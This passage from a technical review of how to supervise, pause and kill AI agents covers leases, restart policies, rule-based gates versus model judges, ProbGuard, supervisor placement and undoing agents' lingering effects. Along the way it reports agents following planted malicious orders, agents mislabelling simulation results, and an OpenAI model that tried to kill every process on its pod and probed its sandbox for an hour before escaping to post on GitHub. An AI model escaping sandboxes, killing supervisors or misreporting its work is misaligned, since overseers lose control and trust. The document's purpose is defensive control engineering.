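The margin allows for clocks that run at slightly different speeds and for the time the local supervisor takes to detect the expiry and act. A speed difference of 100 parts per million adds up to only one millisecond over ten seconds, while a busy computer can delay a check by much more.

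The local supervisor should measure time with a monotonic clock, which doesn't jump when someone corrects the date. On Linux, the usual monotonic clock stops while the computer sleeps, so when a laptop wakes after an hour, the supervisor could treat an expired lease as valid. A supervisor on a laptop should instead use the Linux clock that includes time spent asleep.

#### How long an agent runs after losing contact

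This example assumes a lease of 10 seconds, a margin of 1 second, a heartbeat every 2 seconds, a check every 0.1 seconds and no network delay. A successful heartbeat allows the agent to run for 9 seconds after the local supervisor sent it.

- If contact fails just after a heartbeat, the agent has the full 9 seconds left. The next check may come up to 0.1 seconds late, so it stops after 9.0 to 9.1 seconds.
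- If contact fails just before the next heartbeat, 2 of the 9 seconds have already passed, and the agent stops after 7.0 to 7.1 seconds.

The operator could shorten this delay with a shorter lease, but then a few lost heartbeats would stop a healthy agent. In the next table, the other settings stay the same and each heartbeat is assumed to have an independent 1% chance of failing. An agent sends 43,200 heartbeats a day.

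| Lease | Agent stops after losing contact | Failures in a row that cause a false stop | False stops per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.0–3.1 s | 1 | About 430 a day |
| 6 s | 3.0–5.1 s | 2 | About 4 a day |
| 8 s | 5.0–7.1 s | 3 | One in 23 days |
| 10 s | 7.0–9.1 s | 4 | One in 6 years |

In practice, failures tend to happen together, so the last row is too optimistic. A ten-second network fault makes every agent's heartbeats fail for those ten seconds. Metere found another shared cause of failure. About 28 supervisors sharing one security device tried to renew their leases at the same moment. The device makes about 20 signatures a second, and its queue drops requests that wait longer than one second. Eight of the supervised processes paused for about a second, although nothing was wrong with any of them.

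A false stop does much less harm if the supervisor only pauses the agent. Enclawed also lets a program request permission from its local supervisor before an irreversible step, such as writing out results. The supervisor always allows reversible steps but allows irreversible ones only under a valid lease, so a program that requests permission can stop at a convenient point rather than in the middle of writing a file.

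### Restarting an agent

After a crash there is no process left to resume, but the supervisor can start the agent again. Erlang's OTP library has well-developed rules for when to restart a process. According to its *OTP Design Principles*, the programmer gives each child process one of three restart settings: `permanent` (restart whenever it ends), `transient` (restart only if it ends abnormally) or `temporary` (never restart).

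The supervisor's restart strategy determines what happens to the other children:

- `one_for_one` restarts only the process that ended.
- `one_for_all` ends all the other children as well and restarts the whole set.
- `rest_for_one` restarts the process that ended and those that started after it.

Ten agents working on separate tickets need only `one_for_one`. If an agent relies on a tool server that started before it, `rest_for_one` restarts both when the tool server crashes.

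Some faults recur after every restart, so OTP limits the number of restarts in a given period. Suppose the limit is 3 restarts in 10 seconds, and an agent fails 2 seconds after each start:

| Time | Failure | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | First | Restart |
| 4 s | Second | Restart |
| 6 s | Third | Restart |
| 8 s | Fourth | Give up, since another restart would be the fourth in 10 seconds |

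When an OTP supervisor stops trying to restart a failing child, it terminates all its children and then itself. One agent that keeps crashing can therefore take down healthy agents under the same supervisor. The supervisor above then either restarts the terminated supervisor or terminates itself too. Erlang/OTP's *Supervision Principles*, an early version of the documentation, explains that a level that can't correct an error should eventually pass it to the level above.

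Giving each agent its own supervisor protects the other agents, but restarts multiply across levels of supervision. If two levels each allow 10 restarts, a crashing process can restart 100 times before the upper level reaches its limit.

The default limit is 1 restart in 5 seconds, which suits programs that start in milliseconds. An agent may work for ten minutes before it crashes, so it could keep crashing without ever exceeding that limit. The limit in the example above, 3 restarts in 10 seconds, would not stop even an agent that failed every 4 seconds, and the supervisor would restart it 900 times an hour. Agents therefore need a limit over a longer period, perhaps 3 restarts in an hour. According to the Erlang/OTP documentation, too long a period makes the supervisor count unrelated crashes together.

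Restarting works for many crashes because the cause is often temporary, such as a broken connection or a corrupted value in memory, and a new process starts without it. The causes of misconduct usually remain after a restart, because the new agent has the same model, the same instructions and perhaps the same malicious text in a file it has to read. It may repeat the misconduct, and each attempt can do more damage.

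Automatic restarts can undo a deliberate kill. If an operator kills a `permanent` agent with an ordinary system command, its supervisor restarts it as it would after any other death. A `transient` setting doesn't help, because a forced kill counts as an abnormal end. The operator has to either stop the agent through the supervisor or mark it as `temporary`. Enclawed distinguishes deliberate removal from lost contact. An agent whose lease has lapsed can continue when contact returns, but one that the coordinators have expelled can never rejoin under the same identity.

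### Rules or a second model as judge

Conventional rules can't interpret text, so some developers have a second language model judge the agent's actions. For example, an agent might try to delete a folder called `results`. This could be routine cleaning, or it could destroy the only copy of a month's work. The second model can read the conversation, which may make clear which it is.

Metere chose not to use a model in Enclawed's launch gate. The gate's decision depends only on the site's policy and the text of the command, so an auditor can repeat the check later and get the same result. There is also no model in the gate for an attacker to persuade, even if the attacker has already persuaded an agent to request a harmful job. The gate rejects any command it cannot fully parse.

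Metere tested the gate in five runs with 16 agents each. Some agents received planted orders to start a much larger job than the policy allowed, or a job that would archive the user's home directory. The gate denied all 24 attempts to carry out these orders and allowed all 108 legitimate jobs. But the planted orders broke simple rules. One required 64 parallel processes where the limit was one, and the other used a job scheduler that the policy did not permit. The gate would have allowed an order to run the permitted program with one wrong number.

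Something similar happened by accident, without breaking the gate's policy, when agents had to simulate a fluid at an assigned temperature and report the pressure. In one run, 12 of the 16 agents left out the option that set the temperature, ran the simulation at its default value, and labelled the result with the assigned temperature. Even after Metere improved the instructions, only five of 16 reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own logs.

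Metere found these errors with a conventional program that recalculated each pressure from the log, though a model judge might have noticed some of them. When software can check a task's answer, a task-specific rule may work better than either a general rule or a judge.

A deterministic rule can also be wrong, and it then repeats the same mistake until somebody corrects the code. An early version of the gate read a request for two machines with 32 processes each as two processes instead of 64. The gate also refused a launcher option that one of Metere's own experiments needed, because it did not recognise the option as valid. Operators can find such refusals before they enforce the policy by running the gate in a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything.

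A model judge reads the same kind of text that may have misled the agent, so an attacker can address instructions to it too. If the judge obeyed planted text as readily as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, it could stop a healthy agent or approve a harmful one. It may also give different answers to the same question, which makes its decisions hard to audit.

Small error rates add up over a long run. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 18%. The same arithmetic applies to rules that sometimes cause false alarms, but an engineer can usually find and correct the cause.

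An operator can use both the rules and the judge if the judge can stop an agent but can't cancel a stop triggered by the rules. The time limits, budgets and bans then still apply even if an attacker fools the judge. However, the judge's false alarms add to those from the rules.

### SupervisorAgent

It would be slow and expensive to have a model check every step. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe SupervisorAgent, in which a filter without a model decides when to consult one. After each step the filter checks, in this order:

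1. whether a sub-agent has delivered its final report
2. whether the step produced an error
3. whether the agent is repeating identical actions with identical results, or has taken too many steps
4. whether a tool's output is longer than 3,000 characters

If none of these applies, the agent continues without a check by the model. The limits for repetition and step count depend on the task. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web searches and other tools, the filter used a step interval of eight and looked for loops over five steps. For mathematics problems, it used a step interval of four and looked for loops over three steps.

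The model's options depend on the trigger. After an error, it can correct the output, give the agent advice or start another agent to check the facts. If the output is too long, the model shortens it. If the agent is repeating itself, the model can suggest a different approach or approve the repetition, since scrolling through a long page may be the best way to find something. Simple loop detectors can't distinguish such useful repetition from a stuck agent.

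With GPT-4.1, the average number of tokens per GAIA task fell from about 528,000 to 371,000, a 29.68% reduction after counting the supervisor's own tokens. The overall success rate stayed at 50.91%. It fell on medium tasks and rose on the hardest ones, but each change was only two tasks. The supervisor used 15.45% of all tokens and added less than a minute and a half to the average task. When long outputs were not shortened, the reduction was only 15.96%, so nearly half of it came from shortening outputs, which had little to do with detecting bad behaviour.

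Lin and colleagues designed SupervisorAgent to save tokens, and none of its options terminates the agent. The filter would also miss much of what a safety supervisor should catch. If an agent deleted an inbox with a single command and got a short confirmation, none of the four checks would apply. If it deleted the messages one by one, with a different command each time, the step count would eventually bring in the model, but by then the agent would have deleted several messages.

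### ProbGuard

Most rules react only when an agent has reached a limit. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) try to predict trouble from how similar runs went. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert writes yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. ProbGuard then records runs and counts how often each state follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities in which the next state depends only on the current one. For the household tasks, ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so a transition missing from the recorded runs gets a small probability instead of zero.

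While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. Suppose the recorded runs gave these probabilities:

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| In the kitchen, stove on | 70% finished safely, 30% away |
| Away, stove on | 80% back in the kitchen, 20% away too long (unsafe) |

Let `x` be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and `y` the probability from outside it:

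```
x = 0.7 + 0.3·y
y = 0.8·x
so x = 0.7 / 0.76 ≈ 0.92 and y ≈ 0.74
```

With a threshold of 0.95, ProbGuard intervenes while the robot is still beside the stove. With 0.9 it intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, and with 0.7 only once the robot has been away too long. The calculation doesn't use a language model, so nobody can manipulate the monitor with text.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard can either stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt and let the model revise its plan, which relies on the model's cooperation.

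| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest stop prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Compared with no monitor, unsafe outcomes fell by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49. More than half of the stops that changed the outcome therefore seem to have interrupted runs that would have ended well. The warning preserved far more of the work, but unsafe outcomes were over five times as common as with a stop at the same threshold. An operator might prefer the warning if an unsafe outcome means a broken plate, but its 14% rate of unsafe outcomes is far too high for a task that could start a fire.

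ProbGuard also monitored a simulated self-driving car, whose software uses neural networks and hand-written logic but no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in the safe test scenarios and warned of every violation between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest of these warnings left less time than the 0.1 seconds or so that the monitor needs for its calculation. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, where the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds.

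The accuracy of these predictions depends on the conditions and the recorded runs. If the expert left out something that affects the danger, such as how much water is in the pot, two different situations count as the same state. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario, but by their analysis a formal guarantee on the predicted probability would need at least 185, and a stronger guarantee up to 100,000 for some household tasks. The probabilities also describe how one agent behaved, so an operator who changes the model or its instructions should record new runs before trusting the old thresholds.

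## What makes the stop reliable, and how has it done in tests?

A kill needs no consent from the model, but it does need a supervisor that is still running, notices that it should act, and has permission to end the agent. Six conditions make this likely:

- The supervisor takes no instructions from the agent. The agent may send it requests, but none that can loosen a limit or delay a stop.
- The supervisor has permissions that the agent lacks, so it can end the agent but the agent can't end it or change its files.
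- The supervisor doesn't fail when the agent does, for example because both ran out of the same memory.
- Its code is short enough for a person to read and test in full.
- It fails closed, so if it crashes or loses contact, the agent stops.
- The operator regularly tests it on the machines where the agents run.

The paper *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) extends the rule on permissions to the supervisor's records. Agents must not be able to modify the list of tasks they have started or delegated, because a shutdown uses that list to find those tasks.

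The agent can still communicate with its supervisor. In Enclawed, the runtime for computing clusters, a program can ask to take an irreversible step, but its request cannot renew a lease or change the policy. The program must also present a secret token that the supervisor generated for that launch. In one of Metere's tests, the supervisor refused a process that did not have the token.

### When the agent shares the supervisor's permissions

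By default, Enclawed's supervisor runs under the same user account as the job it supervises. Metere chose this so that users could install Enclawed without a cluster administrator, and acknowledges that the job's account can stop the supervisor. Root can stop it too. If the supervisor were stopped, the job would continue without a lease. The coordinators would remove the job from their membership list after long enough without a renewal, but nothing would pause or kill it. A program that requests permission before irreversible steps would get an error, but one that never does would carry on.

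Metere says this arrangement still confines a hijacked agent. Since the agent's commands run under the same account as the supervisor, that claim seems to depend on another part of Enclawed, the gate that decides which commands an agent may run. If so, the gate protects the supervisor, rather than the kernel's permission checks. A site can instead run the supervisor under a separate account, but this requires the administrator rights that the default design avoids needing.

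An agent can endanger its supervisor without being hijacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unnamed internal model built to work by itself for long periods. After the model got around several restrictions, OpenAI paused its use, added safeguards, and tested them by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. In one case, many file searches were stuck and every shell command hung. The model then tried to send SIGKILL to every process it was allowed to kill on its pod (a group of containers that run together on one machine), but the command timed out and never ran.

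OpenAI lists this among the actions that the new safeguards missed, and judged it low-severity. It doesn't say whether the pod had a supervisor. If one had been running under the model's account, the command could have killed it along with the stuck searches, even though the model was apparently only trying to get a working shell. OpenAI gives no figure for how often such commands occur.

*An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, a software developer's commentary, points out that the account's permissions, not which searches were stuck, determined which processes the command could kill. It recommends giving each run its own user account and PID namespace. The agent could also be allowed to request a restart, which the supervisor would apply only to that agent's job. The agent could then recover from a hung shell without permission to signal anyone else's processes.

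### Where to put the supervisor

The table compares five placements. From the second row down, each adds to the protection of the one above it.

| Supervisor's place | Protects the supervisor from | Still shared with the agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same user account | A crash or hang of the harness | Permissions, kernel, machine | Almost none |
| Separate account | Signals and file changes from the agent's account | Kernel, memory, machine | An administrator has to set up accounts and permissions |
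| Container host, with the agent in a container | Most mistakes by an agent with administrator rights inside the container | Kernel, machine | Container images to maintain; some tools need extra setup |
| Virtual machine host, with the agent in the virtual machine | A crash or takeover of the agent's kernel | Physical machine, software that runs the virtual machine | More memory, slower start, less detail about the agent |
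| Separate hardware | A crash or takeover of the agent's whole machine | Perhaps power and network | Extra equipment, least detail about the agent |

If the agent and supervisor run under separate accounts, the kernel blocks the agent from sending signals to the supervisor. The supervisor then needs special permission to kill the agent, such as write access to the agent's cgroup. The two programs still compete for memory, and if the machine runs out, the kernel may kill the supervisor to free some. A memory limit on the agent's cgroup makes this much less likely.

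Separate accounts don't help if the agent has administrator rights on the whole system, which some coding work requires. So the supervisor should run outside the largest environment the agent can administer. If the agent has administrator rights in a virtual machine, the nearest suitable place is the host.

A supervisor on the host can switch off the whole virtual machine without needing a list of processes. This abruptly stops every agent in that machine and may leave files half written. From outside, the supervisor can easily measure memory, processor time and network traffic, but it has more trouble identifying which process is stuck. An operator can put a second, small supervisor inside the virtual machine to handle ordinary time limits and clean shutdowns, and keep the one on the host for when the inner one fails.

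Separate hardware can be as simple as a small computer that controls the agent machine's power socket. A more expensive option is NVIDIA's BlueField, a data-centre processor that handles networking and runs security services isolated from the host system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for agents, reports that NVIDIA's Sentry design monitors agents from outside the host in this way. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. If the quarantine only cuts network connections, the agent's local processes could keep running.

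### Failing closed

Enclawed stops or refuses a job on any loss of certainty, such as a lapsed lease or a launch command it can't parse. Metere accepts that a compromised machine can therefore stop the jobs it hosts, and regards this as the right outcome.

Munirathinam, who tested whether agents obey halt messages, made the opposite choice in an add-on for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The add-on warns AI agents away from a cluster or blocks their changes. If it doesn't respond, Kubernetes carries out the request anyway, so that a fault in the add-on can't block the whole cluster. That is sensible for a notice that relies on cooperation and that Munirathinam doesn't present as a security control, but a supervisor built that way would leave agents unsupervised whenever it failed.

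The drawback of failing closed is false stops, and Enclawed reduces it by matching its response to the evidence. If the program that shares out the machine's security device exits, the supervisors treat the device as unavailable and pause their jobs until another program takes over. They kill jobs only for more serious events, such as the removal of the device.

Operators have to test fail-closed behaviour, because it depends on code that rarely runs. In Metere's early tests, a heartbeat that the device couldn't sign crashed the supervisor. Another fault could erase the record that a device had reported tampering, so a system designed to stay stopped might have started again. Metere has fixed both faults.

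### How much code has to be right?

Enclawed's runtime has about 9,800 lines of code, plus 4,200 lines of tests covering 178 cases. Bazel's function for killing a process tree has about 30 lines. One person can read that function in a few minutes, but would need days to read Enclawed's runtime and would probably miss something.

Most of Enclawed's code handles leases, coordinators and launch commands. The part that sends signals is much smaller, so an operator can keep the program that kills the agent short and put complicated rules in other programs, which can request a stop but can't cancel one. An error in those rules could then cause a false stop or a missed one, but it couldn't disable the time limit or the operator's kill command.

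For each rule added to two of the newer parts of Enclawed, Metere also disabled the rule in a copy of the program to see whether at least one test would fail. In one case all the tests still passed, which showed that a test was missing.

Metere checked the coordinators with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified description of a system can reach. The description was about 230 lines long, and the largest run covered 90 million states. The check confirmed that if the coordinators committed to two conflicting decisions, their signatures would show which of them had cheated. Within the limits of the description, this is stronger evidence than any number of test runs, because it covers every case. But the description covers only one decision and two rounds of voting, and it doesn't include the code that pauses and kills jobs.

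### Enclawed's timed tests

Metere ran all the tests on one 16-core computer, which hosted the four coordinators, the supervisors and the jobs. In the tests with agents, all 16 agents used Gemma 4, a model with 8 billion parameters.

In one test, Metere killed two of the four coordinators while the agents were working. Enclawed renews a lease only if a quorum of three coordinators agrees, so renewals stopped. All 16 agents and the four LAMMPS simulations then running paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later and stayed paused for 10.2 seconds. The agents sent no new requests to the model in that time. When the coordinators restarted, the agents resumed within about two seconds, and all of them later exited normally.

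In another test, a file stood in for one agent's security device, and Metere deleted the file to simulate removing the device. Enclawed killed that agent and left the other 15 running. The killed agent's simulation was gone 58 milliseconds after the deletion.

Metere also disconnected a real device in a test with 16 LAMMPS processes and no AI agents. All 16 relied on that device, so Enclawed killed them all, the first after 293 milliseconds. Two earlier runs took 285 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds to reach the first kill.

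| Event | Result | Time | What mostly determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum lost, 10-second leases | 16 agents paused | 7.8–7.9 s | Lease length |
| Quorum lost, 6-second leases | 16 simulation processes paused | 3.23 s | Lease length |
| Simulated device removal | One agent killed, its simulation gone | 58 ms | A check every 0.1 s |
| Real device removal | 16 simulation processes killed | 293 ms for the first | A check about once a second |

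The times mostly reflect the settings. If a supervisor checks every 100 milliseconds, it detects a removal made at a random moment after 50 milliseconds on average and 100 at most. A result of 58 milliseconds is therefore about as expected, and a repeat could easily take twice as long. The test software also checked the process only every 100 milliseconds.

The difference between these times matters if an agent works fast. An agent that deletes 50 files per second would delete about 3 more in 58 milliseconds, but about 390 in 7.8 seconds. An operator worried about rapid damage needs a direct kill and can't rely on a lease running out.

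#### The cost of supervision

Metere ran the same simulation three times with Enclawed and three times without it, on the processor and then with a graphics card.

| | Computing time without Enclawed | Computing time with it | Added to the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 12.49 s | 12.45 s | 2.7 s |
| Graphics card | 5.07 s | 5.05 s | 3.4 s |

The differences in computing time are within normal variation, so there was no measurable slowdown. This is as expected, since the supervisor runs beside the simulation and takes no part in the calculation. The roughly 3 extra seconds come mainly from start-up, when each process joins the swarm and obtains its first lease. That is a lot for a job of a few seconds but less than 0.1% of an hour-long one. These runs contained no AI agents, but 3 seconds would matter little for an agent that waits minutes for a busy model.

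#### Who ran the tests

Metere's company sells the security device and develops Enclawed, so these are a developer's tests of its own product. Metere published the scripts, inputs and result files, and a program that marks each test as passed or failed. Other people can keep the keys in software and repeat most of the tests without buying the device. No outside team appears to have published a replication yet, but the paper dates only from late October 2026.

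The paper reports that every test passed, but only after many repairs. Running real agents exposed six faults that scripted jobs had missed. In one of them, the configuration software rejected Enclawed's settings, so nobody could have turned on the launch gate in a real agent. Running on the real device exposed twelve more. Metere deserves credit for listing these faults. Each step towards real use exposed new ones, which suggests that the next experiment Metere names, with many machines on a real network, will expose others.

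### What zero failures prove

Munirathinam's harness stopped all 120 of the runs in which it could enforce a halt. To see what such a count can prove in general, suppose that 120 stops are independent trials and each has the same probability `p` of failing. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)¹²⁰. If `p` were 10%, a clean result would be almost impossible, but if `p` were 1%, it would happen 30% of the time. The usual upper limit is the value at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

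```
(1 − p)^120 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025
```

With 0 failures in 120 trials, the failure rate could still be up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. When no trial fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell that from these trials alone. If it were 2.5%, an operator who tried to stop a thousand agents would have about 25 still running.

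| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Munirathinam uses two-sided intervals, which are slightly more cautious and would put the upper limit for 120 trials at 3.0%. There were no false stops in 60 control runs, so by the one-sided calculation the false-stop rate could still be as high as 4.9%.

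One failure in 120 trials would raise the limit from 2.5% to 3.9%. The operator would presumably find and fix the cause, but the repaired supervisor would be a different program, so strictly the count of trials would start again from zero.

#### When the trials are not independent

As evidence about quorum loss, Metere's test, in which 16 agents paused together, is closer to one trial than to 16, and the table shows how little one trial proves. The agents lost the same coordinators at the same moment, on one computer, under identical supervisors, so a fault would probably have affected many of them at once.

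A deterministic program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same circumstances, so repeating one test a hundred times adds almost no information. Munirathinam's 120 runs are informative mainly because they covered six models.

To learn more from the same number of tests, an operator can vary the conditions. The stop may behave differently when:

- the processor is fully loaded
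- the disk is full
- the agent has hundreds of child processes
- a network drive has stopped responding
- the supervisor has just restarted
- several agents need stopping at once

In Joshi's list of design rules for harnesses, the label "tested" on a rule about every possible case means only that no counterexample turned up in the cases tried. Two of the rules about stopping are labeled "open" instead, which means they are unresolved or that Joshi found them to be false in Crewroom and hasn't fixed them yet.

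#### Conditions that nobody tested

The 2.5% limit applies only to stops made under the same conditions as the trials. It doesn't cover a new operating system, a different container setup or a new model.

The supervisor doesn't consult the agent's model, but it relies on barriers around the agent, and models differ in how they respond to barriers. OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually gave up when a sandbox blocked them, while the long-running model kept trying. In one evaluation it spent an hour searching for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and used it to post a result on the public site GitHub. Years of successful tests with the earlier models would not have predicted this. An operator who changes the model therefore needs to retest the separation between agent and supervisor, though perhaps not the kill command itself.

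### Testing the stop regularly

An operator may not need the emergency stop for months, and a fault in it can go unnoticed until it is needed. For example, an update might change a file permission, or a colleague might move the agent to a machine where the supervisor cannot access the agent's cgroup.

Engineers who build safety systems for factories have the same problem with valves that normally stay open, and they use regular proof tests to find hidden faults. Suppose that such a fault appears once every two years on average, and that each test finds it and leads to an immediate repair. If the fault can appear at any time, it remains hidden for about half the interval between tests:

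| Test interval | Share of the time that the stop is broken |
|---|---|
| A year | 21% |
| A month | 2.1% |
| A week | 0.5% |

The two-year figure is an assumption, but frequent tests have a similar benefit for other values. A one-minute test can run every night unattended.

A useful test starts a harmless agent, lets it create child processes, and triggers the stop. It then checks from outside that the cgroup is empty and records how long the stop took. It should cover every way a stop can begin, including the operator's command, the time limit, lost heartbeats and a crash of the supervisor. Testing only the operator's command would not reveal a broken time limit.

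Joshi's method makes these tests repeatable by replacing the model with a scripted program that returns prepared replies. The tester can then stop the agent at a chosen moment, such as halfway through a reply or while two tools are running, and the test uses no tokens. The operator should still test with a real model occasionally, because Metere found six faults only that way.

### Lessons from functional safety

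Functional safety is the engineering of automatic protection for chemical plants, railways and machinery. One of its basic ideas is the independent protection layer, a safeguard that works whatever caused the danger, even if the other safeguards have failed. A chemical tank might have a control system that regulates the pressure, a separate system that shuts off the inflow, and a relief valve that needs no electricity.

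Independence matters because it allows engineers to multiply probabilities. If two independent layers each fail once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. But suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. This shared cause strikes once in 1,000 demands:

```
both fail = shared cause + separate failures
          ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009
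          ≈ 0.0011
```

The pair now fails about once in 900 demands, eleven times as often as before. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still occur once in 1,000 demands. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on self-driving systems, notes that redundant computers remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors. It favours redundancy through different algorithms or sensors, which are less likely to fail in the same way. For agents, a second copy of the same supervisor on the same machine therefore adds little protection. A time limit on the virtual machine's host adds more, because its code, permissions and clock are all different.

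Metere's tests contain several common causes of failure. The four coordinators could survive the loss of one process, but they shared a computer, so a power cut would have stopped them all. In an early run, 16 agents started at once and each tried to take control of a single security device. The device's replies got lost, and all 16 agents halted although nothing was wrong with the device. Because Enclawed fails closed, the agents lost work but did not run unsupervised.

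#### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have long had to work with controllers that perform well but that nobody can prove safe. The Simplex architecture, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), lets such a controller run the system normally but adds two simpler parts, a safe controller and a monitor that decides when to switch from one controller to the other. Its inventors wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems without risking an accident. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains.

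An agent under a supervisor is in much the same position as the high-performance controller in Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of Simplex as limiting what the learned part may do, without trying to verify it completely. The developer of a model-free supervisor likewise has to verify only the supervisor and the barriers around the agent, not the language model.

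A Simplex monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident, and that point can be calculated from physics. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor must switch to the brakes 2.2 metres from the wall. A supervisor can make similar calculations for a budget, but there is no such formula for how close an agent is to deleting the wrong folder.

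Agents are easier to protect than aircraft in another respect. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that the original design needs a safe controller with a proof of its safety, which can be hard to build, and proposes a version that works without one. For an agent that writes code or reads documents, stopping the process can take the place of a safe controller, since a stopped process does no further damage in most cases. But if an agent runs a service that has to continue, such as directing traffic between servers, stopping it may cause harm. *Safe AI Evaluation* therefore requires a trusted replacement to take over such a service before the agent stops. The operator has to build that replacement in advance and test it together with the kill.

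## What does killing the processes leave undone?

Killing an agent's processes doesn't undo what they have already done. An email stays in the recipient's inbox, and a rented cloud machine keeps running and costing money. An operator therefore also needs separate tools to control the agent's actions, because the kernel can end every process on its own computer but can't take back a payment. Ke, who built Quine on the idea that an agent should be an operating-system process, acknowledges that the process model has no way to revise an action after the agent takes it.

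### Effects that outlast a kill

| Effect | Why it outlasts the kill | Control that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | The recipient's server already has them | An outbox that holds messages for a while; after that, only a correction |
| Half-written files | The disk keeps what the program had written so far | Writing to a temporary file first; restoring a backup |
| Payments | A bank or payment company carries them out | Cancelling before settlement; a refund |
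| Jobs handed to a scheduler | The scheduler runs them, often on other machines | Cancelling by job number |
| Cloud machines | They run in the provider's data centre | Deleting every machine with the agent's label |
| Timed tasks | A system service starts them later | Deleting the entries |
| Valid credentials | The service that issued them still accepts them | Revoking them at that service |
| Agents on other hosts | A different kernel runs them | A supervisor on each host, or cutting off something they all need |

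Killing an agent's processes doesn't cancel jobs the agent has submitted to a computing cluster. When the agent runs `sbatch` with the name of a script, the command hands the script to the scheduler, prints a job number and exits within a second or so. The job may wait in a queue for hours and then run on machines that the agent's supervisor can't reach, so no search for the agent's descendant processes will find it. Running `scancel` with the job number ends the job, so the supervisor needs to have recorded that number. Without it, the operator might have to cancel every job under that user account, including the user's own. If the agent has a separate account, the operator can cancel all of its jobs without affecting the user's.

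Metere surveyed 23 systems that let agents use clusters or restrict what agents may do, and reports that none of them supervises a job once it is running. Several check a job only when the agent submits it. Enclawed, Metere's own product, supervises each process of a parallel job separately, so the operator can kill the job's processes by evicting them from the swarm, even after the agent that started them is gone.

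A timed task can restart an agent after its processes have been killed. `cron`, a Unix service that starts commands at set times, can run a program every night at three from one line of text. An agent may add such a line for a good reason, such as a backup. `cron` starts the program itself, so the program never belongs to the agent's control group. If the line starts the harness, the agent will run again at three. The operator can compare the list of timed tasks before and after a run, or block the agent's account from using `cron`.

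Cloud machines the agent created can keep running after the kill, and the main harm is usually the cost. Ten machines at an assumed $3 an hour each, left running for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, cost $1,800. A machine may also contain its own harness, which makes it another agent that the kill didn't stop. The simplest precaution is to have a conventional program create the machines for the agent, label each one, and delete any that pass an expiry time.

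Killing a process can also leave half-written files on the machine. SIGKILL loses any data still in the program's memory, but not data the program has already passed to the kernel. If an agent was writing a table of 10,000 rows, the file might hold only 6,200 of them, and another program could read it as though it were complete. Careful programs avoid this by writing to a temporary file and renaming it at the end, which replaces the old version in one step. Some programs also leave locks behind. If a kill interrupts `git`, which most developers use to track versions of their code, a leftover lock file can make later `git` commands fail until somebody deletes it.

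### Revoking credentials and cutting network access

A password, API key or access token still works after the agent that used it is killed. A script on another machine may have a copy, as may anyone the agent sent it to. Only the service that accepts a credential can revoke it. Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

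Revoking a token may not take effect at once, because some services check only its signature and expiry time, not a list of revoked tokens. If such a token lasts 15 minutes, a copy can keep working for up to 15 minutes after the agent is killed. An agent with administrator rights may also have made itself a second account, which stays open when the first key is revoked.

If the agent was using its user's own key, revoking that key also locks out the user and any clean-up program that needs it to cancel jobs. So the agent and the clean-up program should each have their own credentials.

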